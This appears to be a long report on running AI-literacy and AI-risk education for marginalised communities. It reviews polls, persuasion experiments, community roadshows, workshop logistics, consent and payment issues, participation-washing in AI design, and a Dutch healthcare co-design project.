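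Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found 73% of Americans very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Being "somewhat concerned" about something that could happen takes much less than calling it likely, so this result doesn't show that concern nearly tripled over the summer. Asked which worried them more, 52% chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose AI agents acting by themselves. While 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until its safety could be evaluated, 47% preferred a slowdown. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development rather than stop it.

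When people don't have to choose between risks, many care about several. In a poll of 2,140 adults in late September, about eight in ten said protecting workers should be a high priority for the government's approach to AI, and about eight in ten said the same of keeping AI under human control (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). A MaxDiff survey would have ranked one above the other. The share of workers worried that technology could make their job obsolete rose from 20% to 27% in a year (Saad, 2026, *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*).

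Concern about AI ending humanity has become more partisan. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* shows that since 2023 this concern has risen from 42% to 61% among liberals but barely changed among conservatives (45% then, 44% now). In Labow's poll, however, similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave human control a high priority. A facilitator with a politically mixed group may therefore do better to ask who should be able to switch off an AI system than whether AI will kill everyone.

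These polls don't show whether AI has become a top issue for more voters, and their headline results mostly group people by party. They give little idea of what people at a food bank think.

### Making a risk feel close

Trippenbach and colleagues think talk of extinction fails partly because people can't relate it to their own lives. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested software that might change this. Participants type in details about themselves, and the software writes the opening of a story in which an event disrupts their life. They then continue the story for six or seven minutes. Whenever they pause, an AI model suggests the next few words, which they can accept or ignore.

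The two experiments were about science funding and attacks on satellites, not AI. In the first, which had 1,007 participants, some used the software to write about waiting 14 months for a specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second, which had 894, some used it to write about a day when a cyberattack disrupted satellites. The researchers compared these writers with people who read an expert-written story on the same subject and people who used the software to write about something unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

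Writing the story made both risks feel closer, by 0.36 and 0.38 standard deviations compared with reading the expert's version. If the answers follow a bell curve, the average writer felt the risks were closer than about 64% of the readers did. The effect on policy views was less consistent. Support for stronger satellite security rose by 0.54 standard deviations compared with reading and 0.67 compared with unrelated writing. For science funding, the figures were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the second could be due to chance. The researchers suspect that people already had firmer opinions about science funding. They asked these questions straight after the task, so the effects may fade.

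In the first experiment, the software had much more effect on people who knew little about the subject. This matters for little-known uses of AI such as welfare scoring, because an organiser who tells a vivid story about an unfamiliar system has more influence over people in a hostel than over a room of software engineers.

Doubting the stories did not do much to stop people being swayed by them either. The most common complaint about the satellite stories was that they were implausible, and one participant called theirs "a bit too doomsday to be believable", yet opinions moved most in that experiment. People who disliked AI were affected about as much as people who liked it. The software will also build a story around any event, including gravity ceasing to work, which is one of the researchers' demonstrations.

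Personalisation is not always so effective. *How generative artificial intelligence is upending theories of political persuasion* (Petrova, 2026) reports research in which highly customised AI messages persuaded people no better than one basic argument. Ashkinaze and colleagues did not test personalisation separately from the writing, so the effort of imagining the event may have produced most of the effect.

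Making a risk feel close can help people see it accurately. A grandmother who thinks voice-cloning fraud only happens to rich people underestimates her own risk, and imagining such a call could correct that. Many of the satellite writers learned something useful, that their card payments depended on satellites, but writing about the attack taught them nothing about how likely it is. A story shows what an event would be like, and people easily take this as evidence that it will happen.

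An emotional exercise becomes manipulation when the organiser makes a risk feel closer than the evidence supports, or relies on people not noticing how the exercise works. A session could ask people to write about the week their benefits stopped because of a false fraud flag, and then tell them that the tool wrongly flags 5 in every 100 honest claims. Anyone who was more afraid than that figure justifies could then adjust. There is no such figure for extinction, so parents asked to write about their own children dying would have nothing to check their fear against, and it would be better not to run that exercise.

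Ashkinaze and colleagues told participants the general scenario beforehand, but they point out that someone else could use the software without telling people. Disclosure is worth having but may not weaken the effect. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues found in an experiment with 1,601 Americans that telling people an AI had written a message did not make it less persuasive (*Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, 2026).

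### Fear with nothing to do about it

A frightening message can also make people stop listening. The communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model in 1992 to explain when this happens. In her model, people first judge how bad the threat is and whether it could happen to them. If it seems minor or remote, they ignore the message. If it frightens them, they ask whether anything would work against it and whether they could do it themselves. If both answers are yes, they tend to deal with the danger. Otherwise, they tend to deal with their fear by avoiding the subject, deciding that the warning is exaggerated or making fun of whoever gave it.

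A card about cloned voices does well by this standard. The loss would be serious and could happen to the reader. A family password would probably work, and anyone can agree on one with their relatives. The card would do worse if it told people to ring their grandson back. Some tenants have no phone credit, so advice that works for most people can leave the poorest readers frightened and unable to follow it.

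Extinction is a poor choice of risk to raise because, although it is as severe as a threat can be and would include the reader, one person can do very little about it. A campaigner might offer a petition, but it would be false to say that a signature will save humanity, and saying that it might help slightly may not relieve the fear.

Trippenbach and colleagues offer a different explanation, based on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people cling to what they already believe. On this account, extinction messages would put people off even if they came with good advice, whereas under Witte's model good advice would help. Giving two groups the same warning, but only one of them a credible action to take, would help to separate the explanations. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for their explanation in the case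 of AI.

The voters Jain describes, who think extinction is likely but rank other issues higher, could have stopped paying attention to the risk. They could also think extinction is a long way off, or have given a quick answer to a question they had never considered. The old analysis of 127 papers on health warnings found that frightening messages work better when they include advice. That supports including advice, but it doesn't prove that fear alone backfires.

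People who are taught about catastrophic risk need something to do, but the obvious things to offer, such as a petition for a ban, support one side of the argument. A fairer choice is an action that people can take whatever they conclude, such as replying to a government consultation or asking a candidate about their plans for AI. These actions may be unavailable or risky for some people, including migrants who can't vote and don't want to sign a letter to the government. A single letter from a tenants' group on everybody's behalf would lower that risk.

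### Telling teaching from campaigning

Campaigning is a legitimate thing to do, and marginalised communities have often won changes by it, as Flint's residents did. The trouble starts when people come for a lesson and get a campaign. An organiser can check a session by asking:

1. If a participant understood everything and still disagreed with the organisers, would they count that as a success?
2. Where informed people disagree, do participants hear the best case on each side?
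3. Do participants know beforehand who is paying and what the payer wants?
4. Would the session still work if the facilitator explained why each story and picture was in it?
5. Can people who reach different conclusions all take the action suggested at the end?

The question about disagreement applies only where informed people disagree, as they do about the chance of human extinction and whether a pause in AI development would reduce it. It does not require anyone to argue that the Dutch tax authority was right to accuse innocent parents.

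Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) is clearly campaign material. The company ran focus groups in July and August 2026 in which participants used dials to register their reactions to messages about AI risk. It recommends a story that begins with current problems such as jobs, data centres, harm to children and privacy, moves on to the Hugging Face attack, and ends with future catastrophe. Engagious reports that this order works with conservative and liberal men and women, which suggests that extinction may do better at the end of a story than it did as one of 18 separate messages.

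As a lesson, the story would fail most of the checks. Its purpose is to win support for "safety guardrails", so it would have failed if a participant understood it and still opposed them. It lists only problems, although many people, including most Black and Asian respondents in the British survey, think chatbots are beneficial. It describes the Hugging Face attack in loaded words such as "escaping" and "deception". The story would probably be less persuasive if a facilitator said, "We start with jobs because this order won the most support in focus groups." The campaign using the story would decide whether to tell people who is paying.

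The *We Are AI* exercise in which participants argue about soup recipes does much better. Participants can prefer any soup, and explaining the exercise's purpose doesn't spoil it, because that explanation is what the exercise is meant to teach. To evaluate the course, its makers asked participants how well they understood AI rather than whether they supported a policy. The later module on scoring families for the risk of child abuse is a harder test, because a fair discussion would need to consider both a parent whom the tool wrongly flags and a child whom social workers fail to protect without it.

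These checks also catch material that favours AI, such as a company workshop that teaches people to write prompts but doesn't mention who might lose work.

A follower of Freire could object that no teaching is neutral, and that these checks would restrain a food bank while technology companies advertise as they please. The objection is partly right, since choosing to start with benefit letters is already political. But the checks allow a facilitator to share her opinions. She can say, "I think the council should scrap this software, and here is the best argument I know for keeping it." Being open in this way makes her somewhat less persuasive and makes it easier for people who depend on the food bank to disagree with her.

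Engagious' running order could even become a reasonable lesson. At the food bank, the group might spend the first hour on their own letters and how to respond to them, since those are the decisions they face. The next half hour could cover the Hugging Face attack, without using the word "escaped". In the last half hour, the facilitator could explain why some experts fear that people will lose control of AI, why others think this unlikely, and how the evidence for this risk differs from the evidence about the letters. If a group campaigning for AI regulation had paid for the room, she would also have to say so at the start.

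## Running sessions in community settings

People have run real sessions like the imaginary one at the food bank. The fullest record comes from Greater Manchester, where a university, a council and several community groups have worked together on such sessions since 2022.

### The AI Roadshows

Computer scientists Latham and Crockett created the Community AI Roadshow and ran three sessions, starting in July 2022. They chose the areas first, then worked with community organisations there. Each session included a meal, which gives people a reason to come even if they don't care about AI. The researchers used printed posters, which work in a room without a screen. Participants used cards to vote on examples of AI, so someone too shy to speak could still give an opinion.

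The researchers also chose which stories to tell on the spot, depending on who was in the room. This is good teaching, but the three groups did not all get the same session, which makes the results harder to interpret.

The 29 people covered by the results rated their own understanding of AI, and their average rating rose from 4.4 to 6.6. *Towards trustworthy AI* reports this as a gain of 33%, which is the 2.2-point rise divided by the later score. The usual method is to divide by the starting score, which gives a gain of 50%.

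There was no comparison group, and nobody tested what participants knew. Results differed between the three sites, but with about ten people at each, one or two enthusiasts could have caused the difference. Librarians and university staff who took the *We Are AI* course also rated their understanding about two points higher afterwards, although that course was much longer and the audience very different. Perhaps both programmes taught people a similar amount, or perhaps people tend to rate themselves a couple of points higher after any friendly session about AI.

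Manchester City Council adopted the roadshows in 2024 and held five more in May and June. According to *Manchester City Council*, a case study by the Local Government Association, which represents English councils, the city chose areas using the Digital Exclusion Risk Index, which estimates where residents are most likely to be left offline. In the free, one-hour sessions, three researchers introduced AI and then led discussions on questions such as whether people would trust an automated decision about social care or let an elderly relative use a self-driving wheelchair.

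About 40 residents came, or roughly eight to a session. Kaleem (2024), in *Greater Manchester People’s Panel for AI continues to inspire and grow*, reports that, of 41 people, 42% were white, 31% Asian and 11% Black, and 24% were 65 or older. The sessions reached a mixed group, but neither account includes the number of participants who lacked internet access or had low incomes, and the people who come to a talk about AI in a digitally excluded area may be its best-connected residents.

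Kaleem reports average increases of 31% in understanding of AI, 34% in understanding that people can challenge automated decisions, and 40% in trust in AI systems, but he doesn't give the starting scores. If the researchers again divided by the later score, the usual method of dividing by the starting score would give increases of 45% in understanding of AI and 67% in trust.

The rise in trust is the hardest of these to judge. The council was exploring AI for its own services, so more trust was convenient for it, but residents would benefit only if the systems deserved that trust. A better test would be to ask people after the session to tell a reliable system from an unreliable one, based on descriptions of both.

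### From the roadshow to the People's Panel

The roadshows also recruited for the People's Panel for AI, a group of residents who question companies, researchers and officials about their plans. Twelve people signed up at the first three sessions, and Latham and Crockett report that nine joined. More than half of those who attended in 2024 expressed interest, which is a much weaker commitment than joining.

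Under Manchester Metropolitan University's *Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI Terms of Reference* (2023), recruits do two days of training on data, how AI learns from it, ethics and the law. They also practise "consequence scanning", which means listing a product's possible effects, intended and unintended, and ways to prevent the harmful ones. The training days usually run from 10am to 3pm, which suits parents of school-age children but excludes many people with daytime jobs.

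In a two-hour panel session, the presenter has 20 minutes to pitch an idea and 10 to answer questions. The panel then withdraws for 25 minutes to scan for consequences while a facilitator takes notes. The panel reports back, the presenter responds, and written feedback follows within eight working days. The private discussion is useful because it's easier to call a product a bad idea when its inventor isn't in the room.

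Presenters may ask everyone to sign a non-disclosure agreement, which might be reasonable for a company's unreleased product. But if the product is a council service, an agreement could stop a panellist from warning the neighbours she represents, so it would be better to limit it to trade secrets.

Council officials told Kaleem that the 2024 panels had challenged their assumptions and pointed out unintended consequences. He quotes no one naming anything the council changed, but a panellist from the Wai Yin Society, a community organisation, planned to add practical AI to its digital skills courses.

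### Making a video at a community café

Some relationships from the People's Panel led to a longer project, PEAs in Pods. PEAs, or Public Engagement Ambassadors, are researchers and other specialists whom the project trained to work with communities. The project's *Raising Awareness of Artificial Intelligence in the Community* describes their work with two groups: the Tatton, a community café in Salford, and Inspire, a community in Levenshulme, Manchester. The team had known some members of both groups for about a year through the panel.

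The ambassadors began by sitting down with members in pairs, asking questions aloud and writing down the answers. Members didn't have to worry about writing, and could ask what a question meant or change the subject. The groups then considered ways to teach their neighbours about AI, including a board game, a sensory garden and a musical, and settled on a video.

The ambassadors also showed them the *We Are AI* comics. Members thought the comics were a good idea for younger people but not useful in their own communities. Library users in New York had helped refine the comics, so testing material with one group doesn't guarantee that it will suit another. Members at the Tatton were completely against using generative AI to help design their own materials, while those at Inspire had mixed feelings.

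The team planned four two-hour sessions but found that these were far from enough. Some people missed sessions, and others joined partway through after hearing about the video from friends. Eight members appeared in the finished ten-minute film. The £7,000 budget covered hiring a student to film it.

The video took longer to make and cost more than an expert's leaflet would have, but local people chose its topics and appear in it, which might make their neighbours more willing to watch. The project does not report whether the neighbours watched it or what they learned.

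### An hour in a village hall

Most groups have neither £7,000 nor a year to build relationships. A community conversation is much smaller. It is an open discussion with simple learning materials, and usually lasts an hour and a half to three hours. *Trialing a Community Conversation on AI for the Citizens' Track* describes a one-hour version that Davies ran for the Women's Institute in Randwick, an English village. Women's Institutes are local clubs that usually meet monthly to hear a speaker. Davies was preparing materials for the Citizens' Track on AI, a project to support public discussions of AI around the world.

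The 31 participants, women aged roughly 40 to 80, sat about five to a table. He gives no indication that most were marginalised, so the session is better evidence about the format than about how to reach excluded groups.

| Minutes | Activity | Problems Davies reported |
|---|---|---|
| 15 | Choose a picture that matches how you feel about AI | He had not planned for the visually impaired members |
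| 10 | Quiz, live demonstration and short history | People had no visual guide to the history, and the handouts were in tiny print |
| 5 | Five possible futures for AI | One participant thought it put too positive a spin on AI |
| 15 | Discuss gradual progress in an area such as work or education | Some felt pushed towards using AI rather than free to reject it |
| 10 | Write a message to industry, government or the community | Time ran short, and he collected only 15 cards |

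In the demonstration, Davies asked his laptop aloud for a short history of AI for a talk to the Women's Institute. An AI agent wrote one and sent it to a small receipt printer. The history compared early AI to following a rigid cake recipe, and later AI to learning to knit by studying patterns. Participants could then discuss the assumptions about them in the text, such as that they bake and knit. Like the amai! deepfake of a teacher, this gave people something they could judge from their own experience, without needing statistics.

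The picture exercise got people talking about AI without requiring technical knowledge, but it relied on sight. Each card had a description or an artist's statement on the back, so another participant could have read it aloud. A facilitator could also skip the cards and start with a spoken question, such as "When did a computer last make a decision about you?"

The problem with the tone is harder to fix because Davies had a good reason for usually giving the fear first and the hope second. He didn't want to leave people frightened after a five-minute talk. But whatever comes last is likely to sound like the conclusion. The next activity then asked for "incremental progress", which is an odd request to make of someone who thinks her surgery should not use AI at all. He could have swapped the order for half of the futures, and asked the people at each table for one use of AI they would welcome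 and one they would refuse.

*Eugene library holds workshop to educate public on how to opt out* (Heffron, 2026) reports on a session with the opposite emphasis, which the Oregon library designed to give people more control over how they use AI. Someone who came hoping to use a chatbot for a job application might have felt as out of place as the sceptics in Randwick. Davies suggests a handout with a range of actions, from writing better prompts to resisting AI, which would serve both groups.

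The 31 participants left 15 cards, so about half probably wrote no message. They may have run out of time, found writing difficult or had nothing to add. Davies had planned for everyone to vote on the most important messages, but there was no time. Treating the cards as the view of Randwick's Women's Institute would therefore mean relying on whoever wrote fastest or felt most strongly. Cutting the history would have freed ten minutes for participants to address decision-makers.

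### Workshops by AI safety groups

The Manchester and Randwick sessions dealt mainly with AI in everyday life. The AI Safety Awareness Project, an American charity, also teaches the public about longer-term risks, and works largely through libraries. Chi Hack Night's *Online* (2026), an event page from a Chicago technology group, lists six state libraries and the library systems of Chicago, Seattle and Oakland among the project's partners.

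The project has tried to reach older people in particular. Seattle Public Library's *Understanding AI for Older Adults* (2025) advertises a series at several branches that requires no experience, though the library cancelled one session. AI Safety Awareness Project's *AI Safety Week O’ahu Events* (2026) includes workshops for kūpuna (elders) in Hawaii.

The AI Safety Awareness Project's *AI Safety & Libraries* (2026), a set of slides for training library staff, combines the two kinds of risk. The slides first cover environmental damage, bias, loss of privacy, misinformation and concentrated power, then how fast AI is improving and AI that designs better AI. They also prepare librarians for questions such as "Can we just turn off AI?" and whether it would be better to focus on harms happening now.

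This order starts with something familiar and makes room for the distraction argument. But some of the slides are misleading. One describes AI as "trained not designed", which fits chatbots but not systems that follow rules people wrote, such as the one Davies mentioned behind Britain's 111 health line. Another has a question about when a company will announce the first artificial general intelligence, which the slides define as AI with the intelligence of a median human. It gives 13 December 2027 as the "actual" answer of a forecasting community. A librarian who repeats that date should say it is a forecast and explain how much the forecasters disagree.

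The slides report over 50 library workshops for more than 1,000 people, or about 20 at each. Turnout varies a lot. Event pages list 67 attendees for the AI Safety Awareness Project's *Where is AI in 2026 and Where is it Going?* in New York, 121 for an online version and four for a session at a Washington library. These counts can include people who registered but never came. The online version had the highest count, but it is of little use to people without an internet connection.

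These figures measure reach. The slides link to a participant survey but include no survey results, so they don't show who came or whether anybody understood AI risk better afterwards.

The closest thing to a result comes from a pilot that tested written explanations, not a workshop. In *Effective AI Outreach*, Wilson, who later joined the project, reports that 100 people spent an average of three minutes on material about catastrophic risks. Afterwards, 79% said they were more concerned and 80% more supportive of federal regulation. The material clearly made an impression, but asking people whether a warning has made them more worried encourages them to say yes, and greater concern doesn't show greater understanding.

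### Recruiting through people others trust

A poster advertising a session on AI risk will mostly attract people who already want to learn about it. The usual alternative is to recruit through an organisation that people know. Kim, Balloli and colleagues (2025), in *RelAItionship Building*, reviewed 37 projects that involved people in developing AI and found that most recruited this way. They also interviewed five researchers, who reported mixed success with cold calls. One said a colleague had emailed dozens of local charities without starting any collaborations.

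Trust was one reason. One researcher said that "you're always working in the wake of whatever the university" has done to a community. A hostel manager may remember an earlier team that collected residents' stories and never came back. An organiser can ask about past projects at the first meeting and offer something the hostel wants, such as help with benefit letters, whether or not the hostel agrees to host a session.

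Each partner also reaches only some people. The same researcher warned that staying "too close to home" means talking to people with the same interests. People who have fallen out with the local charity, or never knew it existed, won't hear about the session. Working with two very different partners, such as a mosque and a food bank, would help more than asking one partner to advertise harder.

The evidence is also one-sided, because Kim and colleagues spoke only to researchers they already knew of, and not to the community groups. It shows what researchers find practical. Nobody has compared partners with posters in the same neighbourhood.

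In City of Boston's *AI Literacy Workshops* (2026), community groups provide the room and the participants, and the city provides a facilitator and free materials at no charge to the groups. The sessions cover scams, misinformation and AI. The arrangement is simple enough for others to copy. A small charity can take part without employing anyone who understands AI, although it has less influence over the content than the members of the Tatton did.

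Holding the session where people already meet may matter as much as who invites them. The Women's Institute meeting, which would have taken place without Davies, drew 31 people, while the Manchester roadshows averaged about eight. The groups differ in too many ways for a fair comparison, but a speaker who visits a regular lunch club doesn't have to persuade people to make a separate trip.

### Payment, benefits and childcare

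PEAs in Pods paid community members £15 an hour in shopping vouchers. It also covered public transport, and taxis for disabled people who needed them. Under the People's Panel's terms of reference, panellists should earn the same rate as a university researcher and never less than the living wage. Matching the researchers' rate treats what panellists know as expertise, and the living-wage minimum protects them if that rate is low.

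Neither document explains how payment affects a participant's benefits, which could matter more than the rate of pay. Suppose someone earns £30 for a two-hour session, and her benefit falls by 55p for each pound she earns. She loses £16.50 and keeps £13.50, which is £6.75 an hour instead of the advertised £15. If her benefit has a strict earnings limit, a small payment could cost her more than she gains.

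Vouchers can also affect a participant's benefits, because a benefits office may count them as income. The rules vary by country and benefit, so an organiser should ask a welfare adviser before advertising a payment. Participants can then choose full payment, a smaller amount or expenses only. The organiser can also help without paying participants, for example by providing a meal, booking a taxi or running a crèche in the next room.

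A crèche would also fill a gap in the panel's childcare policy. Panellists can claim for registered childminders, nurseries and similar services if they ask in advance. That excludes a mother whose sister looks after the children, or whose arrangements fall through on the morning of a session. Checking that public money goes to safe childcare is reasonable, but the poorest parents are probably the least likely to use a registered service.

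### Interpreters, forms and consent

Manchester offered translation, free transport and accessible venues, and the Local Government Association calls these measures vital. The Association doesn't report how many people used them, so readers can't tell which mattered most. An organiser with little money could ask the partner organisation who would otherwise stay away, and spend the money on helping those people attend.

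Interpreting also takes time. If an interpreter has to repeat each sentence, an hour's session holds about half an hour of material. Davies ran short of time even in a single language, so a bilingual group might do better with one picture exercise and one discussion, or with separate sessions in each language.

Before a session, organisers often hand out a form asking for age, ethnicity, disability and income, which may put off the people they most want to meet. Someone who has been through a benefits investigation has good reason to dislike questions about their household, and someone who reads poorly may leave rather than admit it.

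Without the form, organisers can't show whom they missed. Kaleem's breakdown by age and ethnicity was possible only because residents answered such questions. As a compromise, organisers can ask two or three optional questions at the end, once people know the facilitator, and read them aloud for anyone who wants that. They should decide beforehand how they will use each answer, and drop any question whose answer they won't use.

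Consent needs similar care. When the Tatton and Inspire groups decided to make a film, the university needed a new round of ethical approval and separate consent forms for filming and photography, because agreeing to discuss AI in a café is very different from agreeing to appear on YouTube. Members could check the edited video and its captions before the launch. People who join partway through need the same explanation as those who came first.

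Notes are less risky than film, but in a village hall a message could identify its writer even without a name, for example if it mentioned her job or a recent illness. The People's Panel attributes comments to the whole panel. Davies published the Randwick messages word for word after judging that none contained too much personal information. Participants could make that judgement themselves if each card had a tick box for "please don't publish this".

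### When few people come

*When no one shows up (at first)* describes a workshop on AI in hiring that Monique Munarini, a researcher at the University of Pisa, organised for young people. Ten people had registered, but only one was in the room at the starting time.

Munarini extended the welcome instead of cancelling. Within forty minutes three more people arrived, two of whom had never registered, so only two of the original ten came. She dropped the small groups and turned the exercises into one conversation among the four participants. They talked at length about their own experiences, and she could explain ideas individually as questions arose. She thinks people were more open because she recorded only the final presentations.

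The researcher's registration form was partly responsible for the poor turnout. To protect privacy, she asked people for a nickname or a colour instead of an email address, so she couldn't send reminders. But she did ask about their gender identity, profession and whether they belonged to a marginalised group. A form with only an optional phone number field would have been less intrusive for most people and more useful to her. A partner organisation could also send the reminders, so that the researcher never needs anyone's contact details.

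She also could not pay anyone, and unlike her other workshops, this one was not part of a larger event. More people came to the others. One had 11 young participants and another had 14 people who work with AI.

Munarini argues that the diversity of a group matters more than its size. This is partly right for discussions. Four people with different experiences can notice faults in a hiring system that forty similar people would miss. One member of a group of four also went on to help run the next workshop. But four people can't show how common a problem is, and a session with four people reaches only four households, which is too few if the aim is to teach a neighbourhood about voice-cloning fraud.

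An organiser can prepare for low turnout by planning activities that work with three people as well as thirty. Voting cards are pointless with three, but a conversation about one person's letter from the benefits office may go better. It also helps to ask the partner organisation afterwards why the others stayed away. A session that clashed with school pick-up is easy to move, but a new time won't help if people stayed away because they thought the council had already bought the software.

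## Sharing decisions with communities, and the right to refuse AI

People who stay away from a session because they think the main decision has already been made may well be right. *The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) examined 80 research projects that involved people in designing AI, and none of them let participants rule out AI as a solution. This is partly because the researchers searched for papers about designing AI systems, and a project whose participants rejected the idea early on would probably never have produced one. Even so, almost everyone who took part in these projects was discussing how to use AI after someone else had decided to use it.

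### Judging a consultation

Delgado and colleagues drew on nine traditions of participation, from workplace design to democratic theory, and developed questions about an exercise's goal, scope and form. They ask why the organisers want people to take part, what participants can influence, who chose them, and what they do.

The answer to each question can range from consulting people to letting them own the project. Organisers who consult people ask for their preferences. Those who include people let them discuss options that experts have already drafted, and those who collaborate with people let them help create the options. People own a project when they decide both its outcome and how the process runs. This scale resembles Arnstein's ladder, but here an exercise can score well on its form and badly on its scope, which makes it easier to see what needs fixing.

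Members of the Greater Manchester People's Panel for AI question companies and officials about their plans. The goal is to find harmful effects before a product is launched, which helps the presenter and may also help residents. Panellists can criticise the product and suggest safeguards, but this is consultation because the presenter brings the idea and keeps the decision. The panellists volunteered after roadshows in areas that the organisers had chosen. The format is better, because panellists train for two days, discuss each product in private and come back for other products. By comparison, only 18 of the 80 projects met the same people more than once.

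Changing the panel's scope would therefore add more to its power than longer discussions or more training, which would add little. For example, the council could promise not to buy any product until it had answered the panel's objections in public.

Most of the 80 projects had a narrower scope than the panel. All of them let participants shape the user interface, such as how the system explains its results, but only eight let them influence the underlying model and only eight involved them in shaping the system's purpose. Project leads chose the participants in 74 of the projects. The researchers also interviewed 12 people who had worked on such projects, and many said they had wanted to do more but lacked time and money. One admitted that "when I say participatory, I mean two hours", and argued that this was better than nothing.

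That defence is fair if the question is small. Two hours is enough to find out that a letter is confusing, but not to work out what a benefits office should use software for. Delgado and colleagues don't argue that participants should own every project either, and many people with jobs and children would not want the extra work.

### Participation-washing

Participation-washing means using a consultation to make a decision look shared when participants could not change it. Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, warned AI researchers about it with examples from older fields. Development agencies had manufactured local consent for their schemes. Some cities had begun to require workshops before approving building projects, but the experts could hold a workshop and ignore what people said.

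Their warning also covers people who never attended anything. They describe three kinds of participation: work, consultation and justice. Participation as justice means a long partnership that benefits both sides. Participation as work includes labelling images for low pay, or solving the picture puzzles that websites use to check that a visitor is human. Such work improves AI systems, often without the person's knowledge. A company that counted its users' clicks as participation could claim to have involved millions of people. *Power to the People?* (2022) responds that people have to know they are participating. Delgado and colleagues describe an even weaker form of participation, in which researchers use a language model to generate the answers real people might have given.

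Workshop participants can't see the organisers' emails, but the criticisms by Sloane, Delgado and their colleagues suggest some signs to look for, none of which is proof.

| What a participant may notice | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|
| The questions are about wording and screens, never about whether to use the system | An earlier group debated that, and its report is available |
| Nobody can name anything that participants could change | The facilitator doesn't know but can find out |
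| The organisation has already signed a contract | The contract allows it to cancel or make changes |
| Nobody who opposes the system is in the room | The organisers invited opponents, who declined |
| Nobody promises to report back | The date of the decision is still uncertain |
| Publicity says the community "co-designed" the system after one short meeting | A press officer exaggerated, and will correct it |

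A participant can also ask at the start, "What could we say today that would make you stop?" If the answer is "nothing", the session may still be worth attending because it could make the letters clearer. It becomes participation-washing if the organisers later claim that residents approved the system. Participants who suspect this will happen could ask for the answer to be recorded in the written notes, where a journalist or councillor could find it.

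### What companies do

Official guidance recommends that companies do much more than collect comments on screens. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (Kallina, Bohné and Singh, 2025) reviews 56 guidance documents from 29 organisations, including governments, charities and international bodies. Twenty-six of the organisations recommended involving people to give those affected more power over decisions.

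To see whether companies do this, the researchers surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them. Most questions were about one system each person had worked on, which makes it harder for people to describe what ought to happen instead of what did.

The most common reason respondents chose for involving people was to understand their needs (58%). Only 11% chose giving a say to the people the system affects. Most respondents (58%) had involved typical users, but few had involved anyone else the system might affect. While 28% said their system affected the general public, only 4% had involved the public. Similarly, 32% said their system affected people who don't use it, such as a tenant whom a landlord's software scores, but only 11% had involved such people.

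In the sample of 130, these percentages amount to about 36 people who worked on systems affecting the public and about five who had involved the public. Even if all five were among the 36, about 31 had not. The researchers also report no significant link between whether a system affected a group and whether the company involved that group. This is weak evidence and matters less than the low percentages, because a test with only about five people on one side has little chance of finding a link.

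The interviews may explain why the percentages are low. Eight of the ten interviewees said that what people told them could conflict with their company's commercial interests. One had identified serious risks to a vulnerable group, and said managers would act only "when it's bad press and it's gonna affect our numbers". None described working out a system's purpose with the people it would affect.

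The sample was mostly male and based in the UK, so the findings may not apply to companies elsewhere. The researchers also mentioned stakeholder involvement when recruiting, which probably attracted people who care about it. If so, the rest of the industry may involve stakeholders even less.

Kallina and colleagues want laws to require more of companies, such as reporting at the outset how they agreed on a system's purpose with affected communities. This could help, but the building workshops that Sloane and colleagues describe show how a legal duty to consult can lead to consultation in form only. A duty to publish each serious objection, with the company's reply, would be harder to meet with a token workshop.

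### Starting with healthcare instead of AI

A Dutch project tried to involve people before anyone had decided whether there should be an AI system or what it should do. *AI From the Margins (AIM)* (2026) describes eight sessions with 13 women and non-binary people of colour who all relied on Dutch healthcare. A morning group of eight and an afternoon group of five each met weekly for four weeks, for three to four hours at a time.

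The researchers based the sessions on seven preconditions taken from earlier work on research ethics, design and standpoint theory. They consider these preconditions essential but think the techniques could be replaced.

| Precondition | What it meant in the Dutch sessions |
|---|---|
| Reciprocity | The facilitator asked participants what they hoped to gain |
| A decolonising stance, in which participants decide which questions and knowledge matter | Participants wrote the rules themselves, and could reword or reject any of them |
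| Centring minoritised standpoints | Their experiences came first, before any technical material |
| Methodological flexibility | The facilitator changed the plan when participants wanted to discuss something else |
| Availability of refusal | Participants could say that AI had no place, or call off the meeting with officials |
| Accessibility | The sessions took place in a local community centre, with food, and the payments did not reduce anyone's benefits |
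| Co-ownership | Participants had a right to the recordings and knew who else would have access |

The first session did not mention AI. The facilitator, a woman of colour who herself relied on healthcare, asked each person to describe the healthcare experiences that had mattered to them. One woman said she had taken her crying child to a family doctor and been told she couldn't just turn up without an appointment. She went to another doctor, and the child spent two weeks in hospital with a lung virus. Others recognised the story, and the group laughed and said it was no coincidence.

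In the second session, participants turned such stories into rules for healthcare. They wanted doctors to listen and take them seriously instead of "always prescribing painkillers". They all wanted copies of the rules, and one called for a petition to have them implemented.

The facilitator introduced AI in the third session, after participants had drawn pictures of their experiences. The facilitator asked whether AI should have any role in responding to those experiences, then where and how. Participants found this difficult, and one said, "It is hard to think about something I do not have knowledge about." The facilitator then presented a real tool under development that estimates people's risk of heart disease, and let participants keep returning to a recent data breach involving cervical cancer screening.

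The participants decided that their rules should apply to AI in healthcare as well, that developers should study patients' experiences before designing anything, and that patients should be involved throughout. They suggested recruiting people through mosques and community centres. They did not reach a simple yes or no on AI, and some doubted that it would help at all. One had not felt understood by her healthcare provider, and asked how AI "would do that any better".

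Five municipal policy workers joined the final session, three in one group and two in the other. The plan was to write policy guidelines together, but neither group produced any. Instead, participants described how the digitisation of healthcare was affecting them and asked why the system was failing them. They recorded the answers and asked for contact details. Some policy workers appreciated this, but others were frustrated that participants knew so little about AI.

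The researchers call the missing guidelines a "methodological outcome", because the session showed how differently officials and patients saw the problem. That is useful to learn, but the session could hardly have failed if it counted as a success with or without guidelines. A stricter test would be to ask six months later whether the officials had changed anything.

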